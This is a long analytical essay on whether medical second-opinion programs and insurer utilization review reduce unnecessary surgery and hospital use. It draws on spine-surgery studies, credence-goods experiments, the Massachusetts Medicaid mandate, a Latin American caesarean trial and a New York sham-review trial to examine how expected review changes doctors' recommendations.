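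In *Cost-effectiveness of a second opinion program on spine surgeries*, Antonioli, Malheiro and colleagues (2023) followed 1,088 of the hospital's patients for two years. The first surgeons had recommended fusion, which joins vertebrae, to 737 of them, and the second opinion supported it for 40 of those. About 5 percent of the patients who received conservative treatment went on to have surgery within the two years, so most had not merely postponed an operation.

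The study also estimated that 73.5 percent of patients improved by a worthwhile amount under the program, against 65.8 percent if everyone had followed the first surgeon's advice. The researchers projected the second number from patients who had undergone each type of operation at the hospital, assuming that the others would have had similar results. They matched patients on age, sex, disease and initial quality of life, but the operated patients had also passed the program's review, so they may have been better candidates for surgery. For patients whom the program steered to conservative care, the projected difference in average quality of life was small: 0.79 with that care against 0.76 with the original operation, on a scale where 1 is the best health.

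*Clinical outcome analysis in surgical patients enrolled in a Second Opinion Program* (de Oliveira, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2022), a third study from the hospital, followed 100 patients for a year, all of whom had surgery. The first surgeons had proposed 47 fusions, but the program performed only 12, along with 88 decompressions, which are smaller operations that relieve pressure on a nerve. The first and second opinions agreed on the treatment for only 27 percent of the patients. Average pain fell from 7.4 to 2.2 among those who answered the questionnaires. The smaller operations evidently served most patients well, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the larger ones would have served them worse.

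Weyerstraß and colleagues asked the German patients how their health had changed three months after the second opinion. Of the 369 who answered, 60 percent reported an improvement, 27 percent no change and 12 percent a decline. Patients who had followed the second opinion were no more satisfied with their treatment results than those who had not. This is the most direct comparison in any of these studies, and it does not support the view that the second doctor was usually right. But it relies on patients' own reports, and those who followed the advice may have had different conditions from those who did not.

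In other studies, doctors predicted the benefit. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, specialists reviewed the records of 120 patients who had sought a second opinion at a cancer center. They expected the resulting change of treatment to help 42 patients and harm two. The ratio is encouraging, but their predictions amount to a third opinion, and the study did not compare them with what later happened to the patients.

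Meyer and colleagues also had doctors estimate the clinical impact, and the doctors rated the effect on treatment as moderate or major in 31 percent of cases. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* (2015) that the team did not know the outcomes, and that the first diagnosis, the second or neither might be correct.

Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) had found much the same gap in research on the early American programs. Every study they reviewed lacked a proper control group, a full measure of costs and outcomes, or enough patients and time. Three decades later, Gattas and colleagues found no prospective study of spine patients that compared following the first opinion with following the second. A trial could do this by recruiting patients whose two doctors disagree and who would accept either plan, then assigning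 each to one of the plans at random.

### The value of information without a verdict

Defenders of second opinions can grant all this and reply that a second opinion can help a patient without settling which doctor is right. By Pauly's standard, necessity depends on what the informed patient would choose, and two people with the same painful knee may reasonably choose differently if one dreads surgery and the other another year of limping. The second doctor may then have no medically correct answer to find, but the patient can still learn what the alternatives are and how sure anyone is about them.

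Even an unreliable opinion carries some information. In the example with 1,000 patients, the chance that a given operation is unneeded is 10 percent before the consultant's review. It rises to 44 percent if the consultant rejects the operation and falls to under 4 percent if the consultant confirms it. A patient who is barely willing to have surgery might sensibly cancel at 44 percent, while one in severe pain might go ahead.

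Halasy and Shafrin argue that a second opinion can help even if both doctors diagnose perfectly. In their model, a doctor weighs the patient's benefit against the income from each treatment. A doctor paid for each service tends to recommend more treatment than is best for the patient, and one paid a salary or a fixed amount per patient tends to recommend less. A patient who hears from both learns a range that probably contains the best treatment. Their example is Matthew, a 24-year-old firefighter with a disc pressing on a nerve, whose surgeon offers an operation at once and barely discusses the alternatives. By this argument, he would learn more from a salaried doctor than from another surgeon paid for each service.

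Patients report learning from second opinions. In the German program, 72 percent said the second opinion had improved their understanding of their condition, and 64 percent found it helpful in choosing a treatment. In the American program, the most common reason for seeking a second opinion, given by 41 percent, was to get help choosing among treatments. Of the patients surveyed there, 95 percent were satisfied with the service but only 61 percent planned to follow the recommendation, so about a third were satisfied even though they had no firm plan to follow the advice. Patients also seek reassurance. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review of research on cancer patients, reports that between 49 and 81 percent of those surveyed wanted confirmation that their diagnosis or treatment plan was right.

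These patients may have felt better informed without choosing better, and most of them had asked for the advice. The argument also depends on patients being free to disregard the second opinion, so it does not justify the policy of the five states that in 1990 refused to pay for an operation unless the second opinion supported it. With the error rates in the example, such a rule would withhold payment for 70 unnecessary operations and 90 necessary ones.

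## How the prospect of review changes what doctors recommend

A surgeon who knows that a consultant will see the patient may decide not to propose an operation. This is called the sentinel effect, and a program's nonconfirmation rate doesn't count the operations it prevents. The HHS Office of Inspector General credited the effect with the early success of mandatory programs. The office thought voluntary programs lacked it because most patients never sought a second opinion, so surgeons had little reason to expect one.

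### When an unneeded operation is worth proposing

Consider a surgeon who cares only about income and sees a patient who does not need an operation. Let g be the surgeon's gain if the operation takes place, and q the chance that review prevents it. L is any further loss the surgeon suffers when that happens, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. The surgeon also spends some effort, h, on putting the proposal through review, whatever the outcome. Proposing the operation pays, on average, if

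(1 − q)g > qL + h.

Review therefore deters this surgeon only if q is at least (g − h) / (g + L).

Suppose the gain is $1,000 and the effort is negligible. If a rejection costs the surgeon nothing beyond the missed fee, L is zero and the threshold is 1. The surgeon should then propose the operation even if review stops 99 such proposals in 100, because the one approved still brings in $1,000. If each rejection also costs $1,000, the surgeon should not propose the operation once the chance of rejection reaches one half.

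In most second-opinion programs q was lower than the consultant's detection rate, because patients could have the operation even if the consultant advised against it. In Cornell's mandatory plan, about 61 percent of the patients whose surgery the consultant did not confirm had not had it a year later. If the consultant detected 70 percent of unneeded operations, as in the earlier example, q would be about 0.43. L would then have to exceed $1,300 to deter a surgeon who stood to gain $1,000.

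Second-opinion programs imposed almost no L beyond embarrassment. If a consultant did not support a recommendation, the surgeon might lose the fee for that operation, but that fee is already in the formula as the missed gain. The payment penalties in Tennessee, Washington and Wisconsin applied to surgeons whose patients skipped the consultation, whether or not the recommendation was sound. The programs also took little effort from surgeons, since patients did most of the extra traveling. A surgeon who cared only about money should therefore have kept proposing doubtful operations. If the sentinel effect was real, surgeons must have cared about something else, such as a colleague's opinion of them or the trust of their patients and referring doctors.

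Raising L discourages unneeded operations more than needed ones if reviewers reject the unneeded ones more often, whereas raising h burdens every proposal equally.

### Clients who can look elsewhere

In most markets for expert services, no one requires a review, and clients decide for themselves whether to pay for another opinion. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, showed that this possibility can lead experts to specialize. Some treat only minor problems, and clients see them first, going to an expert in major problems only if the first one can't help. An expert who does not sell the major treatment gains nothing by recommending it. The states that prohibited consultants from operating on the patients they reviewed relied on the same logic. In Wolinsky's account, clients' search for other opinions keeps experts in check when another diagnosis is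 cheap, while reputation matters more when it is expensive.

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, studied experts who may not bother to diagnose a client's problem properly. In their model, every service costs the expert the same to provide and pays the same, so an expert who knows what the client needs has no reason to lie. But diagnosis takes effort, which the client cannot see. The client can keep paying for opinions until two match. There are so many possible services that two experts would almost never recommend the same one unless both had diagnosed the problem properly.

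The prospect of a second opinion cannot make every expert diligent. If all experts were diligent, clients would accept the first recommendation they heard, and an expert could then guess and still make the sale. In equilibrium, therefore, some experts shirk and some clients seek second opinions. Price competition further weakens the incentive to be diligent, because experts who earn little from a sale have little reason to work for it, so limiting that competition can improve the outcome. A mandatory second-opinion program avoids part of the problem because patients get the consultation even when they suspect nothing.

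The option of going elsewhere can even make advice worse. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a model by Alger and Salanié in which experts charge similar prices for minor and major treatments. Clients with minor problems then pay well above cost, so a client who learns that her problem is minor can find somebody cheaper. To keep clients from learning this, every expert recommends the major treatment. In a model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, clients can take an accurate diagnosis to a discounter who gives no advice, so experts sometimes recommend too little treatment to keep clients uninformed.

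### Experiments on second opinions

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) reports a laboratory test of the threat of a second opinion, with participants playing experts and clients. Each client had a minor or a major problem, and only the expert knew which. Experts could not provide too little treatment or bill for treatment they had not provided, but they could sell the major treatment to a client with a minor problem. They earned more than twice as much on the major treatment as on the minor one.

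A client who hears that the problem is minor has no reason to look further, but one who hears that it is major may go to a second expert. The first expert then loses the profit on the minor treatment, which an honest recommendation would have secured. In the deterrence condition, g is the extra profit from the major treatment and L is the lost profit on the minor one. Clients who can go elsewhere thus create the penalty that second-opinion programs mostly lacked. Barring the consultant from operating removes a conflict of interest, but it also makes the first surgeon less likely to lose the patient.

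The client's side of the problem explains why second opinions cannot eliminate overtreatment. Let m be the share of problems that are really major, d the share of minor problems for which experts recommend the major treatment, P the price difference, and t the cost of a second opinion. After a recommendation for the major treatment, a second opinion saves the client money only if the problem is minor and the second expert admits it. It is worth buying if

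P × (1 − d) × (1 − m)d / (m + (1 − m)d) > t.

The left side is zero when all experts are honest (d = 0), because there is no lie to discover, and when all of them overtreat (d = 1), because the second expert will repeat the first one's lie. In both cases, nobody should pay for another opinion.

Colombo and Ursino (2020) report in *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns* that, in the main version of the experiment, a quarter of the problems were major, the price difference was about 40 units and a second opinion cost 7. At these values, clients should be indifferent between buying a second opinion and not buying one when experts overtreat about 8 percent or about 75 percent of minor problems. If players are selfish, both rates are equilibria in theory, and there is a third equilibrium in which every expert overtreats and no client checks.

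Mimra and colleagues found that when clients could get a second opinion, experts oversold to 52.7 percent of those with minor problems, significantly less than when clients could not get one. When the researchers made second opinions cheaper, clients bought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further. The market as a whole gained only when second opinions were cheap. When they were expensive, clients spent so much on them that the reduction in overtreatment produced no significant overall gain.

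In another version, experts knew whether they were the client's first or second expert. The client had to buy from the last expert visited, so a selfish second expert would always overtreat, but second experts did so 58.16 percent of the time. Colombo and Ursino infer that about 42 percent of the participants were honest even when they could not lose the sale. If doctors are similar, review has to deter only some of them, but a second expert who can profit from the treatment may be no more reliable than the first.

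Agarwal, Liu and Prasad ran a related experiment based on Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model of careless diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that clients received the correct treatment more often when they could search for a second opinion, and that the market worked better still when searching was cheaper.

In four experiments reported in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available, and were more inclined to think in terms of profit. Their bias grew when they knew the second opinion was of low quality and shrank when they knew it was good and easy for the client to get. Advisers restrained themselves both because they might lose future business and because the second adviser might expose their poor advice. A program that offers second opinions but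 makes them hard to get could therefore do harm, if doctors respond as these participants did.

Practicing dentists hardly responded to the prospect of a second opinion. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28 percent recommended treatment. The patient told some of the dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists gave free advice and was waiting for a reply. Of these dentists, 27 percent recommended treatment, compared with 29 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of this size could miss a moderate effect, and the dentists may have doubted that advice from a website would lead the patient to leave them.

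Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe a field experiment with buyers of life insurance in India. When buyers mentioned advice from another agent, the quality of the new advice did not change overall, but it improved if the earlier advice had been poor. The second agent may have wanted to look more competent than the first, or may have suggested a product the buyer had not already turned down. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that the effect of second opinions on fraud is ambiguous.

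### The fall in surgery under the Massachusetts mandate

The most detailed figures on the sentinel effect in surgery come from the Massachusetts Medicaid program. *Impact of a Mandatory Second-Opinion Program on Medicaid Surgery Rates* (Martin et al., 1982) followed 2,501 referrals for a second opinion. Consultants did not confirm 14.5 percent of the recommendations. Of the patients whose recommendation was confirmed, 85.5 percent had the operation, compared with 31 percent of those whose recommendation was not confirmed. The number of operations covered by the mandate fell by 20 percent.

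The 14.5 percent is nearly twice the 7.7 percent that Gertman and colleagues found in the same state, perhaps because the two studies treated third opinions differently.

These figures can be used to estimate how much of the 20 percent came from the opinions themselves. The table is based on the assumption that, without a second opinion, the nonconfirmed patients would have had surgery as often as the confirmed ones.

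| Second opinion | Patients per 1,000 referrals | Had the operation | Expected operations without a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 855 | 731 | 731 |
| Not confirmed | 145 | 45 | 124 |
| Total | 1,000 | 776 | 855 |

On this assumption, the opinions prevented 79 of 855 operations, or 9 percent. This may overstate their effect, because patients with doubtful cases might already have been hesitant. But even if all 145 nonconfirmed patients would otherwise have had surgery, the opinions would have prevented only 100 of 876 operations, or 11 percent. For operations to have fallen by 20 percent, referrals must also have dropped, by about 12 percent if the opinions prevented 9 percent of operations.

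Surgeons may have proposed fewer operations because they expected review. Some patients may also have given up before seeing a consultant. Or operations may have been declining for reasons unrelated to the mandate.

A before-and-after study cannot separate a sentinel effect from an existing trend. If surgeons were already losing faith in tonsillectomy, for example, they would have recommended it less often in the second year whether or not the state had introduced review. States are also more likely to introduce review when surgery rates are unusually high, and such rates often fall on their own.

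Several years of earlier data would help reveal a trend, and a comparison group would help more. Researchers could compare Medicaid patients with the same surgeons' patients who had other insurance and needed no second opinion. However, a surgeon who becomes more cautious with Medicaid patients may become more cautious with everyone, and the comparison would then understate the sentinel effect. An evaluation in Colorado compared different populations and found lower rates of two procedures among people covered by a second-opinion program, but these people may have differed from the others in health or in their choice of doctors.

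Later developments are just as hard to interpret. By 1990, insurers were telling the HHS Office of Inspector General that second opinions no longer produced the early savings because consultants usually confirmed the recommendation. Michigan officials cited changes in medical practice as one reason for ending their program, and they thought elective surgery had declined partly because doctors had become used to review. If they were right, the program appeared to do little because it had already led doctors to recommend fewer operations. But surgery might have declined for other reasons, or consultants might have grown more lenient. Ending the program did not show which explanation was correct, because Michigan moved the same operations into another review program and doctors still expected a check.

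### Surveillance and publicity

Hysterectomies in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan had increased much faster than the number of women, and in the early 1970s the College of Physicians and Surgeons, which licenses doctors there, appointed a committee to investigate. The committee, which could not stop an operation, drew up a list of acceptable reasons for hysterectomy and checked hospital records against it.

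Dyck and colleagues (1977) reported in *Effect of Surveillance on the Number of Hysterectomies in the Province of Saskatchewan* that the share of unjustified hysterectomies fell from about 24 percent to about 8 percent in the hospitals that the committee reviewed more than once. The total number of hysterectomies in the province fell by roughly a third over a few years.

The committee reviewed operations after they had taken place, so it neither changed patients' minds nor withheld payment in advance. The likely explanations for the decline are therefore deterrence, education or some unrelated change. Surgeons may have feared the licensing body's involvement more than they would have feared a consultant's disagreement. They may also have learned from the list which operations their colleagues considered unjustified. Some of the improvement in the hospitals could have come from surgeons writing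 records differently, though that would not have reduced the provincial total. The study had no comparison province, and the committee began its work after an unusual rise, so part of the decline might have happened anyway.

A Swiss study did have a comparison area. In 1982, the hysterectomy rate in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton, was almost double that of the West Midlands in England, and it was higher in the parts of the canton with more gynecologists and surgical beds. Newspapers and other media publicized the figures from February to October 1984. Journalists asked in one headline whether surgeons were removing too many uteruses, and one daily paper advised women to get a second opinion.

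Domenighetti and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of information campaign by the mass media on hysterectomy rates*, found that the annual hysterectomy rate in the canton of Ticino fell by 25.8 percent after the campaign began and during the following year. Among women aged 35 to 49, it fell by 33.2 percent. In the canton of Bern, where the public received no such information, the annual rate rose by 1 percent.

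This makes a general decline in hysterectomy an unlikely explanation, although two cantons can differ in many ways over two years. The study cannot show whether gynecologists recommended fewer operations because they expected awkward questions, or women refused more of the operations recommended to them. The publicity could have had either effect even if very few women saw a second doctor.

### A randomized trial of compulsory second opinions

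*Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) tested compulsory second opinions in Latin America, where caesarean rates were among the highest in the world. The researchers matched 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the policy. Each hospital had more than 1,000 deliveries a year and a caesarean rate of at least 15 percent. Thirty-four hospitals completed the study, with a total of 149,276 deliveries.

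At the hospitals with the policy, a doctor who decided on a nonemergency caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher rank. The second doctor applied research-based guidelines and discussed the case with the first, who made the final decision. The researchers compared the six months before the policy began with the six months after, in both groups of hospitals. Any trend common to the region should have affected both groups.

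The researchers had hypothesized that the caesarean rate would fall by 25 percent. It fell by 7.3 percent relative to the other hospitals (95 percent confidence interval, 0.2 to 14.5 percent). Most of the reduction came from operations that doctors decided on during labor, which fell by 12.6 percent. The researchers calculated that the policy could prevent 22 of these caesareans for every 1,000 women in labor. They found no measurable harm to mothers or babies, and women in the two groups were about equally satisfied with their care.

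Susan London reports in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* that doctors obtained a second opinion for 88 percent of nonemergency caesareans. The two doctors agreed 96 percent of the time, and the consultation changed the first doctor's decision in only 2 percent of cases.

If those changed decisions prevented 2 percent of caesareans, doctors must have proposed about 5 percent fewer to produce the total reduction of 7.3 percent. By this estimate, roughly three-quarters of the effect came before the second doctor gave an opinion. This is better evidence of a sentinel effect than the Massachusetts figures, because the comparison hospitals control for any general trend. It is still uncertain, because the true reduction could have been as small as 0.2 percent, which changed decisions alone could explain.

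Fear of rejection is also a poor explanation for the 5 percent. The first doctor could overrule the second, and nearly all the hospitals were public or nonprofit, so the doctors may have had little to gain financially from a caesarean. Some may have wanted to avoid defending a weak decision to a colleague. Others may have learned from the guidelines, or found it easier to wait a little longer than to look for a second doctor during a delivery. The trial tested all these influences together.

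Chance differences between the groups may also have affected the result. Before the policy began, the hospitals that later adopted it performed caesareans during labor on 17 percent of women, against 15 percent in the comparison group, so their rate had somewhat more room to fall. But similar proportions of women in both groups noticed or heard that their doctor had consulted a colleague about a planned caesarean. If doctors in the comparison hospitals already consulted each other informally, the trial would have understated the effect of introducing second opinions where doctors normally decide alone.

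Before they knew the results, 54 percent of the doctors who had worked under the policy rated it effective or very effective. While 87 percent considered it feasible in public hospitals, only 41 percent thought so for private ones. A check on financial motives would matter most in private hospitals, where a doctor may earn more from a caesarean, but the trial provides little evidence about those hospitals.

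SUPPORT Summaries' *Do non-clinical interventions reduce unnecessary caesarean section rates?* (2016) puts the effect of the Latin American policy at 19 fewer caesareans per 1,000 women and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Another program, which reviewed every delivery outside its guidelines and kept doctors in the hospital around the clock, had 66 fewer per 1,000 after two years. A statewide peer review program, a mailing of peer review information, and a law that set up peer review boards each made little or no difference.

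Doctors may have expected the weaker schemes to have little consequence, but the studies differed in too many other ways to establish this. Testing the sentinel effect directly requires doctors to believe that someone is judging their requests when in fact every request will be approved. An earlier trial of utilization review did this with a sham review.

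## Utilization review by insurers and the trial that used sham review

A New York City trial used sham review in a health plan that paid doctors for each service. The plan automatically approved every request for half of the people enrolled, while reviewers judged the requests of the other half. *Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues, 1995) reported the results. By then over 90 percent of American health insurance plans reviewed care, and review firms had for years published figures as evidence that review reduced hospital use. Those figures could not separate the effect of reviewers' decisions from other changes in hospitals at the time.

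### A request's path through review

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed private review firms about their work in 1990. GAO's *Utilization Review* (1992) reports 79 firms' answers, which GAO did not verify. The median firm covered 150,000 people.

Before a planned hospital admission, the patient, the doctor or someone on the doctor's staff started the review by calling the firm and describing the patient's history and the proposed treatment. In an emergency, the hospital admitted the patient first. According to the Institute of Medicine, a plan might then require review within 24 to 72 hours.

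A patient who did not call could lose money even if the treatment was plainly necessary. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a large insurer that reduced such patients' benefits by a fixed dollar amount or a percentage of the covered expenses. The penalty gave patients a reason to make sure review took place.

A nurse usually took the call and compared the case with written criteria. Some criteria applied to a particular diagnosis, symptom or operation. Those for removing the appendix, for example, might list acute appendicitis or a perforated appendix. Other criteria disregarded the diagnosis and set out which combinations of medical and nursing services justified a hospital bed, so a case could meet them even if the patient did not need the operation. By 1990, however, 68 of 74 firms said their criteria also covered whether the care itself was appropriate.

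Fifty of 76 firms wrote their own criteria. Experts told GAO that developing criteria should start with the medical literature, and that a panel of doctors should then rate each reason for treatment. They said one set of criteria took about a year to develop. GAO did not check whether the firms followed this process. Firms often treated their criteria as trade secrets, so a surgeon might not know what standard a request had to meet.

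If the case met the criteria, the nurse approved it. Otherwise it went to a second reviewer, usually a doctor, who relied more on clinical judgment than on the written rules. The average firm had about 85 doctors as advisers or consultants but only between four and five on its full-time staff. Formally, the firm only advised the insurer, which decided whether to pay but often followed the advice.

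Once the patient was in the hospital, the firm kept checking whether the stay should continue, a step called concurrent review. Nurses again made most of the early decisions.

A doctor or patient could appeal a decision by calling the firm and supplying more information. The answer took from hours to weeks. In 16 firms, a person who had advised against an admission also did the first review of the appeal. People appealed few decisions, but many of those appeals succeeded.

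### Shorter stays more than fewer operations

Reviewers refused only about 1 to 2 percent of cases and reversed some of those refusals on appeal, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1989). They preferred to negotiate with the doctor. Until the late 1980s they mainly questioned where, when and for how long a patient would receive care, rather than whether the patient needed the procedure.

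The firms in the GAO survey reported a similar pattern for 1990. In reviews before admission, they approved an average of 13,103 requests unchanged and 9,835 with a shorter stay. They recommended refusing an average of 860 because the medical need was unproven. Different firms answered each question, so exact percentages can't be calculated from these averages, but shortened stays clearly outnumbered refusals.

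In *Effects of Utilization Management on Patterns of Hospital-Care*, Wickizer and Lessler (1998) studied 49,654 privately insured adults whose care a utilization management program reviewed between 1989 and 1993. At admission, reviewers refused care or required outpatient treatment for fewer than 1 percent of them. Yet they approved 25,197 fewer hospital days than doctors had requested, and 83 percent of that reduction came from concurrent review, which takes place during the hospital stay.

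The reduction averaged about half a day per patient, but mental health patients, who made up 5.7 percent of the total, accounted for 54.7 percent of the lost days. That works out to an average of nearly five days for each of them and about a quarter of a day for everyone else.

Wickizer and Lessler measured the gap between the days doctors requested and the days reviewers approved. This gap would exaggerate the effect of review if doctors requested more days than their patients needed because they expected a cut, and understate it if they requested fewer days to avoid an argument. The program also became stricter between 1990 and 1993, when the number of days it approved fell by 15 to 50 percent, depending on the type of admission.

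This kind of review is poorly suited to finding unnecessary surgery, because a hospital can shorten the stay for an operation the patient never needed. To question the operation itself, firms could send the patient to another surgeon, and 64 of the 79 firms did so in some cases. When GAO asked firms which operations they most often advised against, 29 of 37 named hysterectomy, 15 named removal of the tonsils or adenoids, and 13 named nasal surgery. All three had been on the Massachusetts list in 1978.

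### Before-and-after figures

Review firms advertised their results by comparing a client's hospital use before and after review began. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) gives one firm's figures for three corporate clients. Hospital days per 1,000 people covered fell by about a third at each client between the year before review and the second year of review. They fell from 579 to 389 at a food and chemical company, from 627 to 416 at an aerospace company, and from 1,065 to 703 at a consumer products company.

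Hospital use was also falling among people whose care was not reviewed. Surgeons were learning to do more operations without an overnight stay, there were more outpatient facilities to do them in, and payers were restricting what they paid for inpatient care. Among Americans under 65, hospital days per person began to level off and then drop in the late 1970s, and dropped faster in the 1980s. A before-and-after comparison includes this wider decline in the estimated effect of review.

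It also counts the effects of anything else the employer did as effects of review. Deere & Company, the farm machinery maker, introduced review in 1977, and its employees' hospital days fell by 21 percent in 36 months. During the program, Deere's staff visited hospitals to discuss how they used their beds. In 1980 the company also began offering health maintenance organizations, which provide care for a fixed payment per member and usually hospitalize patients less.

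The review firms also decided which clients to write about. The Institute of Medicine found the firms reluctant to publish their analyses even when the results were favorable.

### Comparisons with people who had no review

The Institute of Medicine gathered several comparisons of people with and without utilization review. Three of them give the change in hospital days per person for both groups.

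| Comparison | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, 1983–85 | Down 24% | Down 12% |
| One insurer's clients, matched by industry, region and other traits | Down 14% | Down 7% |
| Aetna, six quarters ending December 1987 | Down 4% | Down 2% |

In all three, hospital days fell about half as much without review as with it, so anyone who looked only at the reviewed groups would have credited review with about twice the reduction that the comparisons support.

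Even the remaining half may not be due to review. Review was optional in Massachusetts, and both percentages are measured against the 680 hospital days per 1,000 people that the whole traditional plan recorded in 1983. If employers with healthier workers chose review, those workers' hospital use was already below 680 days before it began.

*The Effects of Utilization Review Programs on Health Care Use and Expenditures* (Feldstein, Wickizer and Wheeler, 1988) compared employee groups with and without review, using one insurer's claims for 1984 to 1986. The researchers controlled statistically for some differences in the employees, their illnesses, their benefits and the local medical market. They concluded that review reduced hospital admissions by 13 percent, inpatient days by 11 percent and total medical spending by 6 percent. Together with a companion paper published the following year,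 this became the most influential study of the subject.

Review reduced spending once but did not slow its growth afterwards, so the employer continues to pay 6 percent less than it would have without review. Premiums for conventional insurance rose by an average of 11 percent from 1987 to 1988. If spending grows at that rate, a 6 percent reduction returns it to its level about seven months earlier.

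Only groups that had used hospitals heavily before adopting review showed significant reductions. Reviewers may have found more to question in those groups, but unusually high use also tends to fall back toward the average without review, which would produce the same pattern.

Reviewers turned down only 1 or 2 percent of cases, so refusals can't easily explain the 13 percent fall in admissions. Reviewers also moved some patients to outpatient care, but at the firms GAO surveyed this was less common than refusal. Either doctors proposed fewer admissions because they expected review, or the groups differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

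Aetna's own researchers had a larger sample, with 122,299 employees in its review program and 296,519 outside it. Admissions fell by nearly 8 percent in the program and by 1 percent outside it. Inpatient medical and surgical costs rose by 5 percent in the program and by 9 percent outside it. The researchers estimated a gross saving of about 12 percent over the six quarters, but warned against applying that estimate to other periods or employers. They had not yet analyzed data from before the program, so they could not rule out that trends in the two groups already differed when it began.

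Scheffler and colleagues (1988) used quarterly claims from Blue Cross plans for 1980 to 1986 to try to estimate the effect of each step of review separately. Plans that reviewed admissions in advance had fewer admissions and outpatient visits, but they did not pay less per member for inpatient or outpatient care. Concurrent review was associated with lower inpatient payments and higher outpatient payments, and its effect on total payments was not statistically significant. Refusing to pay hospitals after treatment was associated with lower use and lower payments on every measure.

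This doesn't show that refusing payment afterwards works best, because in most of those years over 95 percent of the plans had a policy of doing so, which left very few plans to compare them with. The researchers also didn't know how many members each program covered, so a plan whose program covered 1 percent of its members counted the same as one whose program covered 90 percent.

### Care that moved out of the hospital

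Hospital days are a poor measure of savings if patients receive the same treatment elsewhere. The Employee Benefit Research Institute's *Issues in Health Care Cost Management* (1991) reports that plans with review in the Houston area had significantly lower inpatient charges but higher outpatient charges. In the Los Angeles area, plans with review had lower outpatient and total charges, because each admission cost less. Review may therefore save money in one market but mostly shift spending from inpatient to outpatient care in another.

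Care can also move between hospitals. Blue Cross of Greater Philadelphia introduced review through its 1985 contracts with local hospitals. From 1984 to 1986, inpatient days fell by 23 percent at the hospitals under contract. Inpatient days rose by 28 percent at the other hospitals, most of which specialized in fields such as mental health and rehabilitation.

Some of this movement was intended. An operation that is safe without an overnight stay should usually cost less that way, and the patient may prefer to go home. But outpatient care also had fewer controls on its use and price, and review itself cost money. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 1989 that review had reduced hospital use for some purchasers beyond what other changes could explain. It found the effect on their total costs less clear, and concluded that review had not changed the long-term growth of spending. Insurers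 had meanwhile lowered their own estimates of the savings.

The institute put more trust in the general pattern than in any one study. It noted that researchers had rarely randomly assigned people to review, and that those who analyzed the data knew which groups had been reviewed. Studies with the same biases can reach the same wrong result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Automatic approval in New York City

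The New York trial avoided the main weakness of the earlier comparisons because employers, patients and doctors neither chose nor knew who got real review. The researchers compared 3,702 people under real review with 3,743 under sham review, in which every request was approved. Both groups followed the same rules and expected a decision.

Utilization review programs of the time tried to move surgery and treatment for psychiatric disorders or substance abuse from inpatient to outpatient care, replace long hospital recoveries with care at home, and have patients tested before admission rather than during their stay. If reviewers' decisions achieved much of this, people under real review should have used hospitals less.

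Rosenberg and colleagues found no difference in hospital use between people under real review and those under sham review. The plan paid an average of $7,355 per person under real review, about 7 percent more than the $6,858 it paid under sham review. The difference had a P value of 0.06, which means that if review had no effect on payments, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about six times in a hundred.

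That evidence is too weak to show that real review raised costs, but it makes a substantial saving from the reviewers' decisions unlikely. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the P value, runs from roughly $20 less per person under real review to $1,000 more. The 6 percent saving that Feldstein and colleagues reported would have been about $410 per person, far outside this range. The interval is approximate because a few very expensive patients can distort average medical spending.

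Real review did reduce surgery. The people under real review had 1,255 procedures of the kinds for which the plan required a second opinion, compared with 1,365 among those under sham review. That was about 7 percent fewer per person, or about 95 fewer procedures than the reviewed group would have had at the other group's rate.

The reviewed group did not make up the difference in procedures the following year, so patients had probably not just postponed them. But the trial does not show that the procedures they went without were unnecessary, and some patients may have given up when real review took longer or required more of them.

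The reduction in these procedures may have been too small to measurably affect hospital use or payments. The 95 procedures amount to one for every 39 of the 3,702 people, so the savings could easily be obscured by the costs of everyone's other care. Patients who avoided a procedure may also have needed other treatment.

### What the sham review could not measure

Doctors in New York who expected a reviewer to question a hospital stay had the same reason to hold back whichever group the patient was in. If this sentinel effect had prevented a thousand admissions in each group, it would have produced no difference in hospital use between them. The trial measured only the effect of reviewers' decisions among doctors and patients who already expected review. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the trial could not measure deterrence.

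The trial is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that review reduced admissions by 13 percent. Feldstein and colleagues compared reviewed groups with unreviewed ones, so their estimate includes the effects of deterrence and the trouble of applying as well as the reviewers' decisions. If both results are right, nearly all of the fall in admissions happened before a reviewer gave an answer. Similarly, in the Latin American caesarean trial, the rate fell even though the second doctor changed few decisions. Alternatively, much of the 13 percent may have come from differences between employers rather than from review.

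To decide between these explanations, the New York trial would have needed a third group whose doctors knew that nobody would review their requests. Comparing that group with the sham group would have shown the combined effect of expecting review and having to apply for approval. The comparison between the sham group and the group under real review would still have shown the added effect of the decisions.

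Even a third group might not have settled the question, because doctors who become more cautious with one plan's patients may do the same with everyone's. The Institute of Medicine reported a suggestion that review works like herd immunity, so that once it covers half to three-quarters of insured people, the rest benefit too. Nobody had tested this systematically, but after one insurer campaigned for same-day surgery, overnight surgery declined among other payers' patients. Such spillover would also have narrowed the gap between the two groups in New York, since a refusal for a patient in one group could make a doctor more cautious with patients in the other.

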